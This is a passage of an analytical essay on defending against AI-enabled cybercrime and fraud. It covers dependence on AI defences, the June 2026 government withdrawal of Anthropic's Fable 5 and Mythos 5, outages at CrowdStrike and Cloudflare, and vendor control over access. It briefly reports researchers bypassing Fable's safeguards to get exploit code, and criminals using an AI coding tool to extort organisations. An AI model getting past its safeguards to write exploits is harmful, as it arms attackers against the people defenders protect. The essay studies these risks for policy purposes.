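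In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) kept placing orders for almost two years. Nearly all the accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what the researchers found when they next ordered after an account fell out of use.

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
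| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

A complaint usually forced the seller to find another bank, which was expensive but rarely put it out of business. Complaints worked much better against pirated software. In November 2011 a large software maker, which Savage (2013) identifies as Microsoft, began complaining about every seller, and it complained again each time one opened a new account. Within weeks sellers were announcing that their banks had frozen their accounts, and one participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", meaning the trade in pirated software.

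Pharmacies were richer and the complaints against them less thorough, so many survived by changing their methods. Some described themselves to the bank as cosmetics or grocery shops. By mid-2012 nearly 70% of pharmacy payments carried a false category, up from about 10% in 2010. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones, so the brand's owner had no grounds to complain, and some turned to Western Union for payment.

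Sellers also tried to spot investigators among their customers. Some demanded a photograph of the buyer's identity card, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. McCoy (2016) later reported that payment processors working for counterfeiters had built systems to block test purchases, using anti-fraud software and shared blacklists. The arms race had resumed, but now the criminals needed a detector, and they lost a sale each time it blocked a genuine customer.

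Nobody has measured how much less spam people received as a result. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* noted in 2019 that sales of pirated software and unlicensed drugs had fallen, but software had also become cheaper, and much of it had moved online, where it is harder to copy.

### Protecting people or catching criminals

Closing accounts is a response to crime, and Anderson and colleagues wanted more of the world's security budget spent on response, above all on finding and jailing criminals. They cited a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on preventing spam. They also estimated, very roughly, that the world spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software and $400 million on policing cybercrime.

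Anderson and colleagues argue that a few gangs cause many of the incidents. Arresting one group might therefore remove a large part of the problem, though police who see huge numbers of fake websites conclude that it is too scattered to tackle. Shutting down a gang's hijacked computers without arresting anybody achieves less, because the gang can buy replacements. In 2012, criminals could pay others between $3 and $130 to infect a thousand computers. Arrests need the cooperation of the country where the gang lives, and Anderson and colleagues say Russia had not cooperated enough.

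Richard Clayton, one of the researchers, summed up the 2019 results by saying that people spend more on cyber defence than they lose (Schneier, 2019, *The Cost of Cybercrime*). A reader of Schneier's post raised a good objection by asking how much they would lose with no defences. If $10 of protection cuts a loss from $30 to $5, the protection costs twice the remaining loss and is still worth buying. To show that people overspend, the researchers would need to know how much the last dollar of protection saves, which their figures don't include.

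The case for more policing doesn't depend on that comparison, since it could be worth spending more on arrests even if the present spending on protection is right. AI has probably strengthened the case, because attackers now lose very little when a break-in is blocked, while a prison sentence is as severe a penalty as ever.

### What the three redesigns had in common

In each case, someone was able to change a system that everybody used. Visa and Mastercard write the rules for most of the world's card payments, so they could act against both copied cards and spammers' banks. The EU could require immobilisers in every new car sold in Europe. A single shop could not have made anyone's card harder to copy by buying a chip terminal in 2004.

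In each case, the party that could prevent the abuse had a reason to do so. Shops without chip terminals and banks that served spammers faced losses or fines. Carmakers lose nothing when a thief takes a customer's car, so the EU legally required them to fit immobilisers. That worked just as well, which suggests that a government doesn't have to shift the loss to the party that can prevent it if it knows exactly which measure it wants.

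Finally, each redesign targeted one specific act, whether copying a stripe, hot-wiring an ignition or collecting card payments through one of three banks. Honest customers didn't need to do any of these, so the redesigns put little burden on them.

### Which AI abuses could be redesigned away

Payment fraud comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Phone wallets already extend the chip's one-time code to online shopping, although a criminal who talks a customer out of a passcode can still get round it. Scams have no single weak point to fix at the victim's end, because a criminal can invent any story, with or without AI. But like the spammers, the criminal needs an account to receive the money. Britain now makes the receiving firm pay half of most refunds, which gives the firm a reason to check who its customers are. The comparison with spammers is imperfect, since scammers can borrow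 or rent ordinary people's accounts at any bank, and can ask victims to pay abroad or in cryptocurrency.

In cybersecurity, Microsoft, Apple and Google control the systems that most people use, so they can make passkeys the normal way to log in. Writing software in a safer programming language can also remove a whole class of flaws. But these changes close only some of the ways in. Attackers have many others, such as badly configured routers, and each needs its own repair. The makers of faulty software have also seldom paid for the break-ins it allows. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, will require makers of connected products to fix flaws for years after the sale. Updates reach phones much faster than immobilisers reached cars, but hospitals' old machines may take as long to replace as cars do.

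AI detection is arguably necessary while such changes are under way. A bank in 2004 could not wait for every shop in the world to buy a chip terminal, so it had to screen payments in the meantime. This is a reason to adopt AI temporarily, and it weakens as the new design spreads. It is also a poor reason to delay the new design, as American card companies did for about a decade after Britain's change.

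An unsupervised essay has no comparable gap to close, because students have to be free to read, draft and ask for help at home, where they can use a chatbot on the same computer. AI companies could refuse to write essays or watermark their output, but many requests for help with an essay are innocent, and students could switch to an open model. A university can change its own assessments without anyone's permission, as Sydney did, but it then gives up some of what the essay taught. In the short term, employers and honest graduates bear more of the loss from cheating than the university does.

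Harmful speech is harder still to prevent by redesign, because people publish lies and truths in the same way. Platforms can remove particular opportunities for abuse, such as Grok's ability to undress people in photographs, or the option to review a product without having bought it. Blocking payments might also work against abuse that somebody sells, such as subscriptions to apps that make fake nude pictures, but it cannot stop propaganda or harassment that nobody pays for.

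Using payment companies to police speech also causes problems that chip cards did not. In July 2025 the games site itch.io removed its adult games from its search results after pressure from payment companies, while it checked which of them broke the companies' rules. Many of the games were legal, and their makers had no way to appeal to the companies that had objected.

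## Dependence: what happens when the defence is withdrawn

An AI filter works only while a supplier keeps running and updating it, and the supplier might go out of business, make a mistake, or receive a government order to stop. By contrast, an immobiliser fitted to a car in 1998 would still work if its manufacturer had gone bankrupt a year later.

### A test for dependence

Dependence is different from heavy use, though people often call a defender dependent when they mean only that it uses a tool a lot. A software company may run AI over its code every day without depending on it, because it would keep the repairs if the AI were withdrawn. Dependence is also different from lock-in, which is difficulty changing provider. A bank that could move its payment screening to another company within a week isn't locked in, but it may still depend on having some screening. A firm with a five-year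 contract for an email filter probably is locked in, but it may not be dependent if its clerks still phone suppliers to check before paying.

One way to test for dependence is to ask whether a defender that lost the tool tomorrow would be as safe as it was before adopting it, less safe, or unable to operate.

The fair comparison for a defender that loses its tool is with a similar defender that faces today's attacks and never adopted the tool, because attackers change too. In the earlier example, each firm received ten fake invoices a month. Suppose cheap AI now lets the gang send 20. A firm that lost its filter but had kept its telephone rule would lose £2,000 a month, twice as much as before it bought the filter. It would lose the same amount today if it had never bought the filter, so the gang caused that increase. A firm that had given up the telephone rule would lose £20,000 a month,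 and the extra £18,000 is the cost of its dependence.

Recovery time also matters. A firm can bring back a telephone rule within days, but a bank that has dismissed its fraud investigators might need a year to hire and train new ones.

Some of the earlier cases differ widely on the test. Washington State University cancelled its AI detector in the middle of a semester, and teaching and marking went on, though some instructors complained. A bank that lost its card screening would let through thousands more frauds a day unless it declined far more legitimate payments. If TikTok lost its automated moderation, its staff could check only a tiny fraction of uploads, so it would have to restrict posting drastically or stop enforcing most of its rules.

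### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos went only to selected defenders and had fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

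The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, so most users were without it for less than three weeks.

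Defenders could still use all of Anthropic's other models and Daybreak, OpenAI's model for finding and repairing flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Cosmic, a company whose AI agents help run websites, describes in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* how agents moved automatically to the older Opus 4.8. Cosmic still recommended that model for most work after Fable returned. Some defenders also kept Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they had, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

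### Did defenders come to harm?

The withdrawal disrupted some work. In *Sovereign by necessity*, a paper on national dependence on AI, the computer scientists Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski (2026) write that businesses with the models built into their operations had to stop mid-task. Customers who reached the models through other companies' cloud services lost them at the same time. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost access to Fable.

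None of these accounts names an organisation that suffered a break-in, or missed an attack, because it had lost the models. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that the shutdown hurt defenders, but it explains only what defenders use such models for and gives no case. There is no public evidence that defenders came to harm, though such harm would be hard to see, since a company that misses a flaw usually doesn't know it.

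There are also reasons to think any harm was small. The public had used Fable for only three days, so few organisations had had time to drop an older defence. Many software projects also already knew of more flaws than they could fix. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by late May, and that programmers had patched 97 of them. He takes this as a reason to let the projects use the models. Still, with about 1,500 known flaws open, a pause of under three weeks in finding new ones probably made little difference. But the models can also write repairs, so the pause may have delayed some fixes.

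Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote, as quoted by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that such models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but also that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". It is hard to argue both claims strongly. If other models were about as good, the order gave little protection, but defenders also lost little. If Mythos was much better, defenders lost more, but the government had a better reason to worry about who else might use it.

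Fable also came back with a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the filter would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen the Amazon findings, wrote on X that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, Axios reported. Other experts feared that AI companies would remove abilities defenders already used, to avoid the same treatment. Defenders could then lose some of a tool's abilities without anyone formally withdrawing it, and might not notice for some time.

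### Access that a government can revoke

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a government can order the withdrawal of a leading model at any time, without notice, and that customers usually have no remedy in their contracts. They do not conclude that defenders were harmed. Companies commonly plan for a supplier's technical failure or bankruptcy, but here the supplier was working normally and was legally barred from continuing the service. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

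The loss of access in June 2026 may have been a one-off, since most users soon had the models back. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, though they admit that they are generalising from a single case. That case shows that access can be revoked, but not how often it will be. They also describe the danger as mostly a future one, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings that a better model wouldn't fix.

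The most obvious protection is an open model, which a defender can run on its own computers and no supplier can switch off. How much this helps depends on how far the open model trails the one it replaces. Woodward and Rogoyski cite government tests from July 2026 of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The tests measured the ability to attack, but a software maker looking for its own flaws before attackers find them needs many of the same skills.

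Woodward and Rogoyski call such a fallback "a floor, not parity". They think it would be good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, but would leave defenders at a disadvantage against attackers with stronger models. K3 also isn't cheap to run, because its developer recommends using at least 64 specialised AI chips. A small firm would have to rent it from a hosting company, which could also be ordered to stop offering it.

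They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, and to keep an open model as well. They also want organisations to carry out the dependence test for real by regularly practising the switch to the fallback, so that losing a supplier would weaken their defence without removing it. Similarly, a US presidential memorandum from the same month as the withdrawal tells national security agencies to buy AI from several suppliers and keep control over the systems they rely on.

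### When the defence itself breaks

A defensive tool can also do harm by breaking while it is still installed. CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, where it can see almost everything but an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new descriptions of suspicious behaviour without updating the program itself.

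One type of description, introduced in early 2024, had room for 21 pieces of information about an event, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm until 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out the first description that used the 21st. Falcon tried to read that piece from a part of memory that didn't hold it, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had missed the problem because it was written as if Falcon supplied all 21.

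CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so they couldn't download the correction, and someone had to delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes a machine, repairing all 8.5 million that way would take more than two million hours. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Criminals exploited the confusion with fake repair tools that installed malicious software.

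CrowdStrike markets Falcon as an AI product, but the faulty file contained behaviour patterns for ordinary code to match, so machine learning did not cause the crash. The companies also weren't necessarily dependent on Falcon, since their computers would have kept running without it, though with less protection.

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began in a system that uses machine learning. Cloudflare carries traffic between visitors and about a fifth of all websites. Its bot-detection model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program instead of a person. Every few minutes, Cloudflare sends its machines a new file listing the request characteristics the model should consider.

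That morning, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began returning duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 characteristics, but the duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200. The software that carries customers' traffic couldn't handle the oversized file and crashed, so visitors saw error pages. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and full recovery took nearly six.

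Some customers were on an older version of the software, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a score of zero. Because a low score means a probable bot, sites that blocked low scores turned away people too. Many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare to change their settings, because the login page used Cloudflare's own bot check, which had also failed.

Some sites managed to send their traffic around Cloudflare, and the journalist Brian Krebs reported that they then faced attacks it normally blocks. Aaron Turner, a security specialist, told Krebs that some companies might have been less careful about their own security because they were counting on Cloudflare to make up for it. If so, they had become dependent on Cloudflare, because losing it left them less safe than if they had never used it. But Turner was describing what he thought likely, and nobody has measured how common it is.

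Both companies sent new instructions to machines all over the world within minutes. Suppliers of detection have good reason to do this, because their products have to keep up with attackers, but it is risky. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare caused another failure when it rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change broke about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes.

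After a faulty update file crashed about 8.5 million computers, CrowdStrike began releasing such files in stages. Sending the faulty one to 1% of its customers' machines first might have limited the crashes to about 85,000. But under a staged release, the other 99% wait longer for protection against a new attack. Structural defences, such as blocking connections between laptops, mostly avoid this trade-off.

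### Losing the skill to work without it

A defender can also become dependent when its staff lose the ability to do the work themselves. No one seems to have measured this by testing security analysts, fraud investigators or content moderators without AI before and after they began to use it. The research firm Gartner has forecast that three quarters of security monitoring teams will lose basic analysis skills by 2030 because they rely too much on automation and AI.

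The nearest evidence comes from medicine. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. After it was introduced, doctors did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

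In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of six percentage points could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

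This is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the AI made the doctors worse. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the earlier 28.4%. AI usually raises the detection rate in trials, so something else had probably changed as well, perhaps the workload or the kind of patient. The study is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

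If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it while still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, so occasional practice might not be enough to maintain security analysts' skills.

The comparison works best for jobs where people scan a lot of material for rare signs of trouble, such as moderating videos or sorting security alerts. An analyst who sees only the alerts AI selects gets less practice at recognising the others. The comparison is much weaker for a fraud investigator who spends the day persuading scam victims not to pay, because the AI doesn't do that part of the job.

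A small study of pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with the automation switched off. Most could still control the aircraft well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and noticing failed instruments. A security analyst might similarly remember how to isolate a laptop but be slower to notice an intruder moving through the network.

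An organisation loses skill much faster by dismissing people. Meta and TikTok have been cutting human moderators, and a company can't retrain people who no longer work there. Hiring fewer beginners causes a less visible loss, because experienced analysts usually learned the job by working through the routine alerts that companies now want AI to handle.

### Reliance compared with the alternative

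The usual reply is that every useful tool creates reliance. Hospitals rely on electricity, and nobody suggests they do without it. On this view, reliance is acceptable if a defender faces less risk with the tool than without it, even counting the risk that the tool will fail.

Some evidence supports the reply. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM survey in which companies that extensively used AI and automation in security had breaches that cost over $2 million less on average. But those companies may also be richer and better run, so AI might not have caused the whole difference.

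Suppose attacks cost a firm £100,000 a year without defensive AI and £30,000 with it. Once in ten years the AI fails badly and costs the firm £200,000, or £20,000 a year on average. With AI, the firm therefore loses an average of £50,000 a year, half what it would lose without it, and is better off if the AI costs less than £50,000 a year. A widely reported outage is therefore a weak reason to reject a tool that otherwise works.

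But the reply doesn't justify giving up the fallback. Hospitals rely on electricity too, and they keep generators in case it fails. If a second supplier, written procedures and a yearly drill cost £5,000 a year and reduced the damage from an outage to £50,000, the average yearly cost of outages would fall from £20,000 to £5,000, saving the firm £10,000 a year after paying for the fallback.

The comparison can also be unfair to other defences if "without the tool" means doing nothing. If the firm could spend the same money on separate administrator passwords, blocked connections between laptops and tested backups, and these cut its losses to £40,000 a year with no risk of a large outage, they would be a better purchase than the AI. All these figures are invented, and a real firm would struggle to estimate them, particularly the chance of a failure that hasn't happened yet.

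A firm weighing its own risk also leaves out what happens when thousands of others lose the same tool at once. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can usually take patients to another, but on 19 July 2024 the next hospital might have been running Falcon too. Each hospital pays for its own fallback but shares the benefit with its neighbours, so hospitals will tend to prepare too little. Regulators could require hospitals to practise working for a day without the tool, which would also show which older procedures staff still remember.

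## Vendor power: who controls access, price and terms

A hospital that practises working without its AI tool can also bargain harder, because the supplier knows the hospital could leave. A supplier that doesn't have to worry about customers leaving has vendor power. It can decide who gets the defence, set the price and conditions of use, and decide what its tool treats as abuse. It can also learn from all its customers' data, which makes its product hard for a newcomer to match.

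### Who got Mythos

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: the technology companies Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

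The list included one American bank and no European ones. According to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*, Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access, arguing that banks could not realistically test their systems against attackers who had such a model. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the matter on 4 May. Switzerland's financial regulator disagreed, warning that immediate, broad access could endanger banks because the model's findings might overwhelm the staff who had to deal with them.

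In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One objection was that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity. The company replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The US National Security Agency was already using the model. iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reports that in May Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to let British banks try Mythos, but their access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration".

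On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). On 12 June the US government's export order shut down the newer Mythos 5. When the government partly lifted the order on 26 June, it exempted only organisations on an approved list, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change that list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

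In mid-July, big British banks still had no date for getting access to Anthropic's Mythos. The few banks in Britain that had it were mainly the local operations of American lenders, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners got it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The agency did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By contrast, OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

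European politicians had pushed for access in the meantime. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* lists a letter from 30 members of the European Parliament and an invitation to a public hearing, which Anthropic declined because of the short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the Commission had also said it would secure access if necessary once its enforcement powers over AI companies began in August. The Commission hasn't said whether this pressure made a difference.

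Anthropic had less control over access than its critics often assumed. It chose the first members, but from late April the US government decided how far the programme could grow. A bank in Frankfurt was shut out either way, but the remedy depends on who is responsible. Competition law can deal with a company that favours its business partners, but not with another country's export licensing.

### What had changed by October

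In August Anthropic started offering the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Business customers could use it to scan their own code in Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Security companies could also build the model into their products, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A user who receives only a suggested repair can't ask the model to write an attack.

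On 6 October the company opened Mythos models to anybody who could pass its checks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
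| Specialized | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Members of Project Glasswing moved to the Specialized level. Big British banks had still been waiting for the model in July, but a freelance researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could now hope to get a newer version within two days. Exclusive access for basic defensive work therefore lasted about six months.

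From 15 December, even the programme's lowest level requires a phishing-resistant login method, such as a security key, and bans long-lived access codes. Companies therefore have to adopt one of the best non-AI defences before they can use the AI defence.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its own programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April added further levels for people willing to prove they work in security, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. At the same time it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests from approved users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was still choosing organisations one by one.

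SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI doesn't think it practical or appropriate for anyone to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and wants access to depend on verification and accountability instead. But OpenAI still writes the verification rules, and it hasn't always been able to apply them. On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

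### The argument for staged access

An AI model's ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. If a company gives a strong new model to everyone at once, attackers can start exploiting flaws before defenders have repaired them. If it gives the model to nobody, defenders can't use it to prepare before a rival company, a thief or a foreign state has something similar.

Supporters of staged access, also called differential access, want developers to give defenders a head start. They would give a model first to organisations that can keep it secure and whose work protects many others, such as the makers of operating systems. A school benefits from their fixes without using the model. The developer would then let in more defenders as the risk falls. If a model is too dangerous to share even with the first group, the developer can run it and share only the results.

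How much the head start helps depends on how many flaws defenders repair in that time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. But between the launch and late May, open-source projects patched only about 14 a week of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. At that pace, clearing the rest would take two more years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were new. Anthropic has since set up a $35 million fund, paid in credits for using its models, partly to speed up repairs. Still, giving more people the model in April would not have helped volunteers who were already behind, and would have made a leak more likely.

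### The company as arbiter

The main objection is that private companies now decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the programme's first members, sell security products, so any competitor outside it was at a disadvantage.

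Strict entry conditions also favour organisations that are already well protected. A bank can easily provide background checks, company-owned devices and certified testers, but a small water company with two IT staff probably can't. Security products that run the model in the background could help the water company if it can afford them and has someone to act on the results.

Anthropic now publishes its criteria, and unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. But its own staff judge most applications, and it says it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In April the company suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be better placed to do such work. That body could hear appeals and would have no products to sell, but it could not have stopped the June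 export order.

Anthropic has a clearer conflict of interest over products. A security company needs Anthropic's approval for each Mythos-based service it wants to sell, and Anthropic sells its own product, Claude Security. The published criteria don't mention whether an applicant competes with Anthropic, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

### What defenders pay

Anthropic promised the Glasswing members up to $100 million in credits. After that, Mythos Preview would cost $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes, five times the price of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time. A job that involved reading ten million tokens of code and writing one million tokens of analysis would cost $375. That is cheap compared with a human expert's fee, but a large software maker might need thousands of such jobs.

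The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million, because the company values them at its list price. They also encourage members to build their work around its model, a common reason software companies offer free trials.

Ordinary security software costs most organisations more. In 2025 CrowdStrike's list prices ran from about $60 a year per device for its basic package to about $185 for its enterprise package. A hospital with 2,000 devices would pay about $370,000 a year for the enterprise package, before any discount. These packages include much that isn't AI, so the price of the AI alone is hard to work out.

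One sign of vendor power is whether customers leave after something goes wrong. CrowdStrike reported that it kept 97% of its subscription revenue in the quarter after its faulty file crashed millions of computers, down less than half a percentage point. Customers may have stayed because replacing the software on every machine is slow and risky, or because they still thought it was the best available. CrowdStrike also gave many of them extra products for free, so they had some bargaining power.

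Colleges pay little per student for AI detection. A 2025 investigation by the news organisation CalMatters found that the California State University system was paying Turnitin more than $1.1 million that year, including about $163,000 for its AI detector. With roughly 460,000 students, that is about $2.40 per student in total and 35 cents for AI detection. At that price a college doesn't need much evidence that the detector works before buying it, and students bear the harm of false accusations.

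The length of the contracts is more worrying than the price. CalMatters found that UC Berkeley had signed a ten-year deal with Turnitin worth nearly $1.2 million, although Berkeley is one of the universities that don't allow Turnitin's AI detector in misconduct cases. Long contracts can give a college a lower price, but they also remove its easiest way to object to new terms, such as those on training AI with students' work that led British universities to leave.

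### What a supplier learns from its customers

Large email providers learn about new spam sooner because they have more users, and suppliers of other defences gain in the same way. Suppose a trick hits each company once in 50 years on average, and a detector needs 50 examples to learn it. A supplier with 500 customers sees ten cases a year, so it needs five years to collect enough examples. A supplier with 10,000 needs three months, and one with 100,000 needs nine days.

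The largest supplier's advantage over the second-largest matters only if attackers change their methods within those three months. Against a slower attacker, a market could support several suppliers with 10,000 customers each. Size matters much more against spammers, who can reword a message every day.

A non-profit or a public authority can run the data pool instead of a company. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, shares fingerprints of known abuse images with platforms, so a small website can block the same pictures as Facebook. Since 2024 Singapore's central bank has run a system through which six large banks warn one another about customers who show signs of financial crime, though it covers money laundering and similar crimes, not scams on the public.

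Organisations can share an image's fingerprint or a criminal's account number more easily than the data an AI model learns from. A fraud model needs full payment records, and an email filter needs people's messages, which companies often can't legally share. One way around this is federated learning, in which each organisation trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting adjustments. In 2025 Swift, the payment-messaging network that banks own jointly, tested the method with 13 banks. The shared model found twice as many known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data. The test used ten million artificial transactions, so the gain might be smaller with real payments.

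Access rules can also give a supplier more data. Anthropic requires most members of its verification programme to let it keep records of their use, so that it can look for misuse. A supplier could also learn from such records which systems its customers are worried about. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on cloud systems they control, which would reduce this problem.

### Who defines the threat

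Every detector depends on a definition of abuse, which the supplier usually writes. Pangram flagged far more of the abstracts that Gemini had only polished than GPTZero did, so a university that switched from one to the other would change how many students it suspected without changing its own rules.

AI companies also decide which security work to treat as an attack. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it sent risky security requests to a weaker model, and admitted that this would catch some legitimate work too. Its October rules let an individual researcher use Mythos to confirm a flaw, but only organisations can apply for the access level that covers writing code to exploit one. The rules ban denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, at every level, so a company that wants to test whether its own website could survive one apparently has to use another tool.

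There are good reasons for each of these rules, and a supplier that allowed everything would help criminals. But a supplier has to write one definition for thousands of customers, and a news story about misuse hurts it much more than a researcher's blocked request does, so it will tend to block too much. A company that uses a telephone rule writes its own definition of a suspicious payment and can change it the same day.

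### Selling to both sides

Some critics accuse AI companies of profiting twice, by selling the models that people misuse and then selling the defence. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to extort money from at least 17 organisations, and in November it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used the tool against about 30 targets. It now sells Claude Security to organisations that fear such attacks. The link is closer in education, where Undetectable AI offers both a humanizer, which beat the leading detectors in Karr and colleagues' tests, and an AI detector.

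Sales to criminals can't be the main motive of the large AI companies. At $168 a run, 10,000 attacks like those in the Zero Energy test would bring in about $1.7 million. Fear of attacks is worth far more because it can persuade thousands of banks, hospitals and governments to buy a defence. A company could gain from that fear without selling to an attacker, which is why Schneier was suspicious of Anthropic's hints about Mythos.

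One reply is that restricting a model means giving up sales. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market when many businesses would have paid for it, which is good evidence that it wasn't only trying to make money from both sides. It is weaker evidence against the milder charge that profit was one of its motives, because scarcity also made Mythos famous, and Axios pointed out that selective access lets companies limit the danger while still making money from the model.

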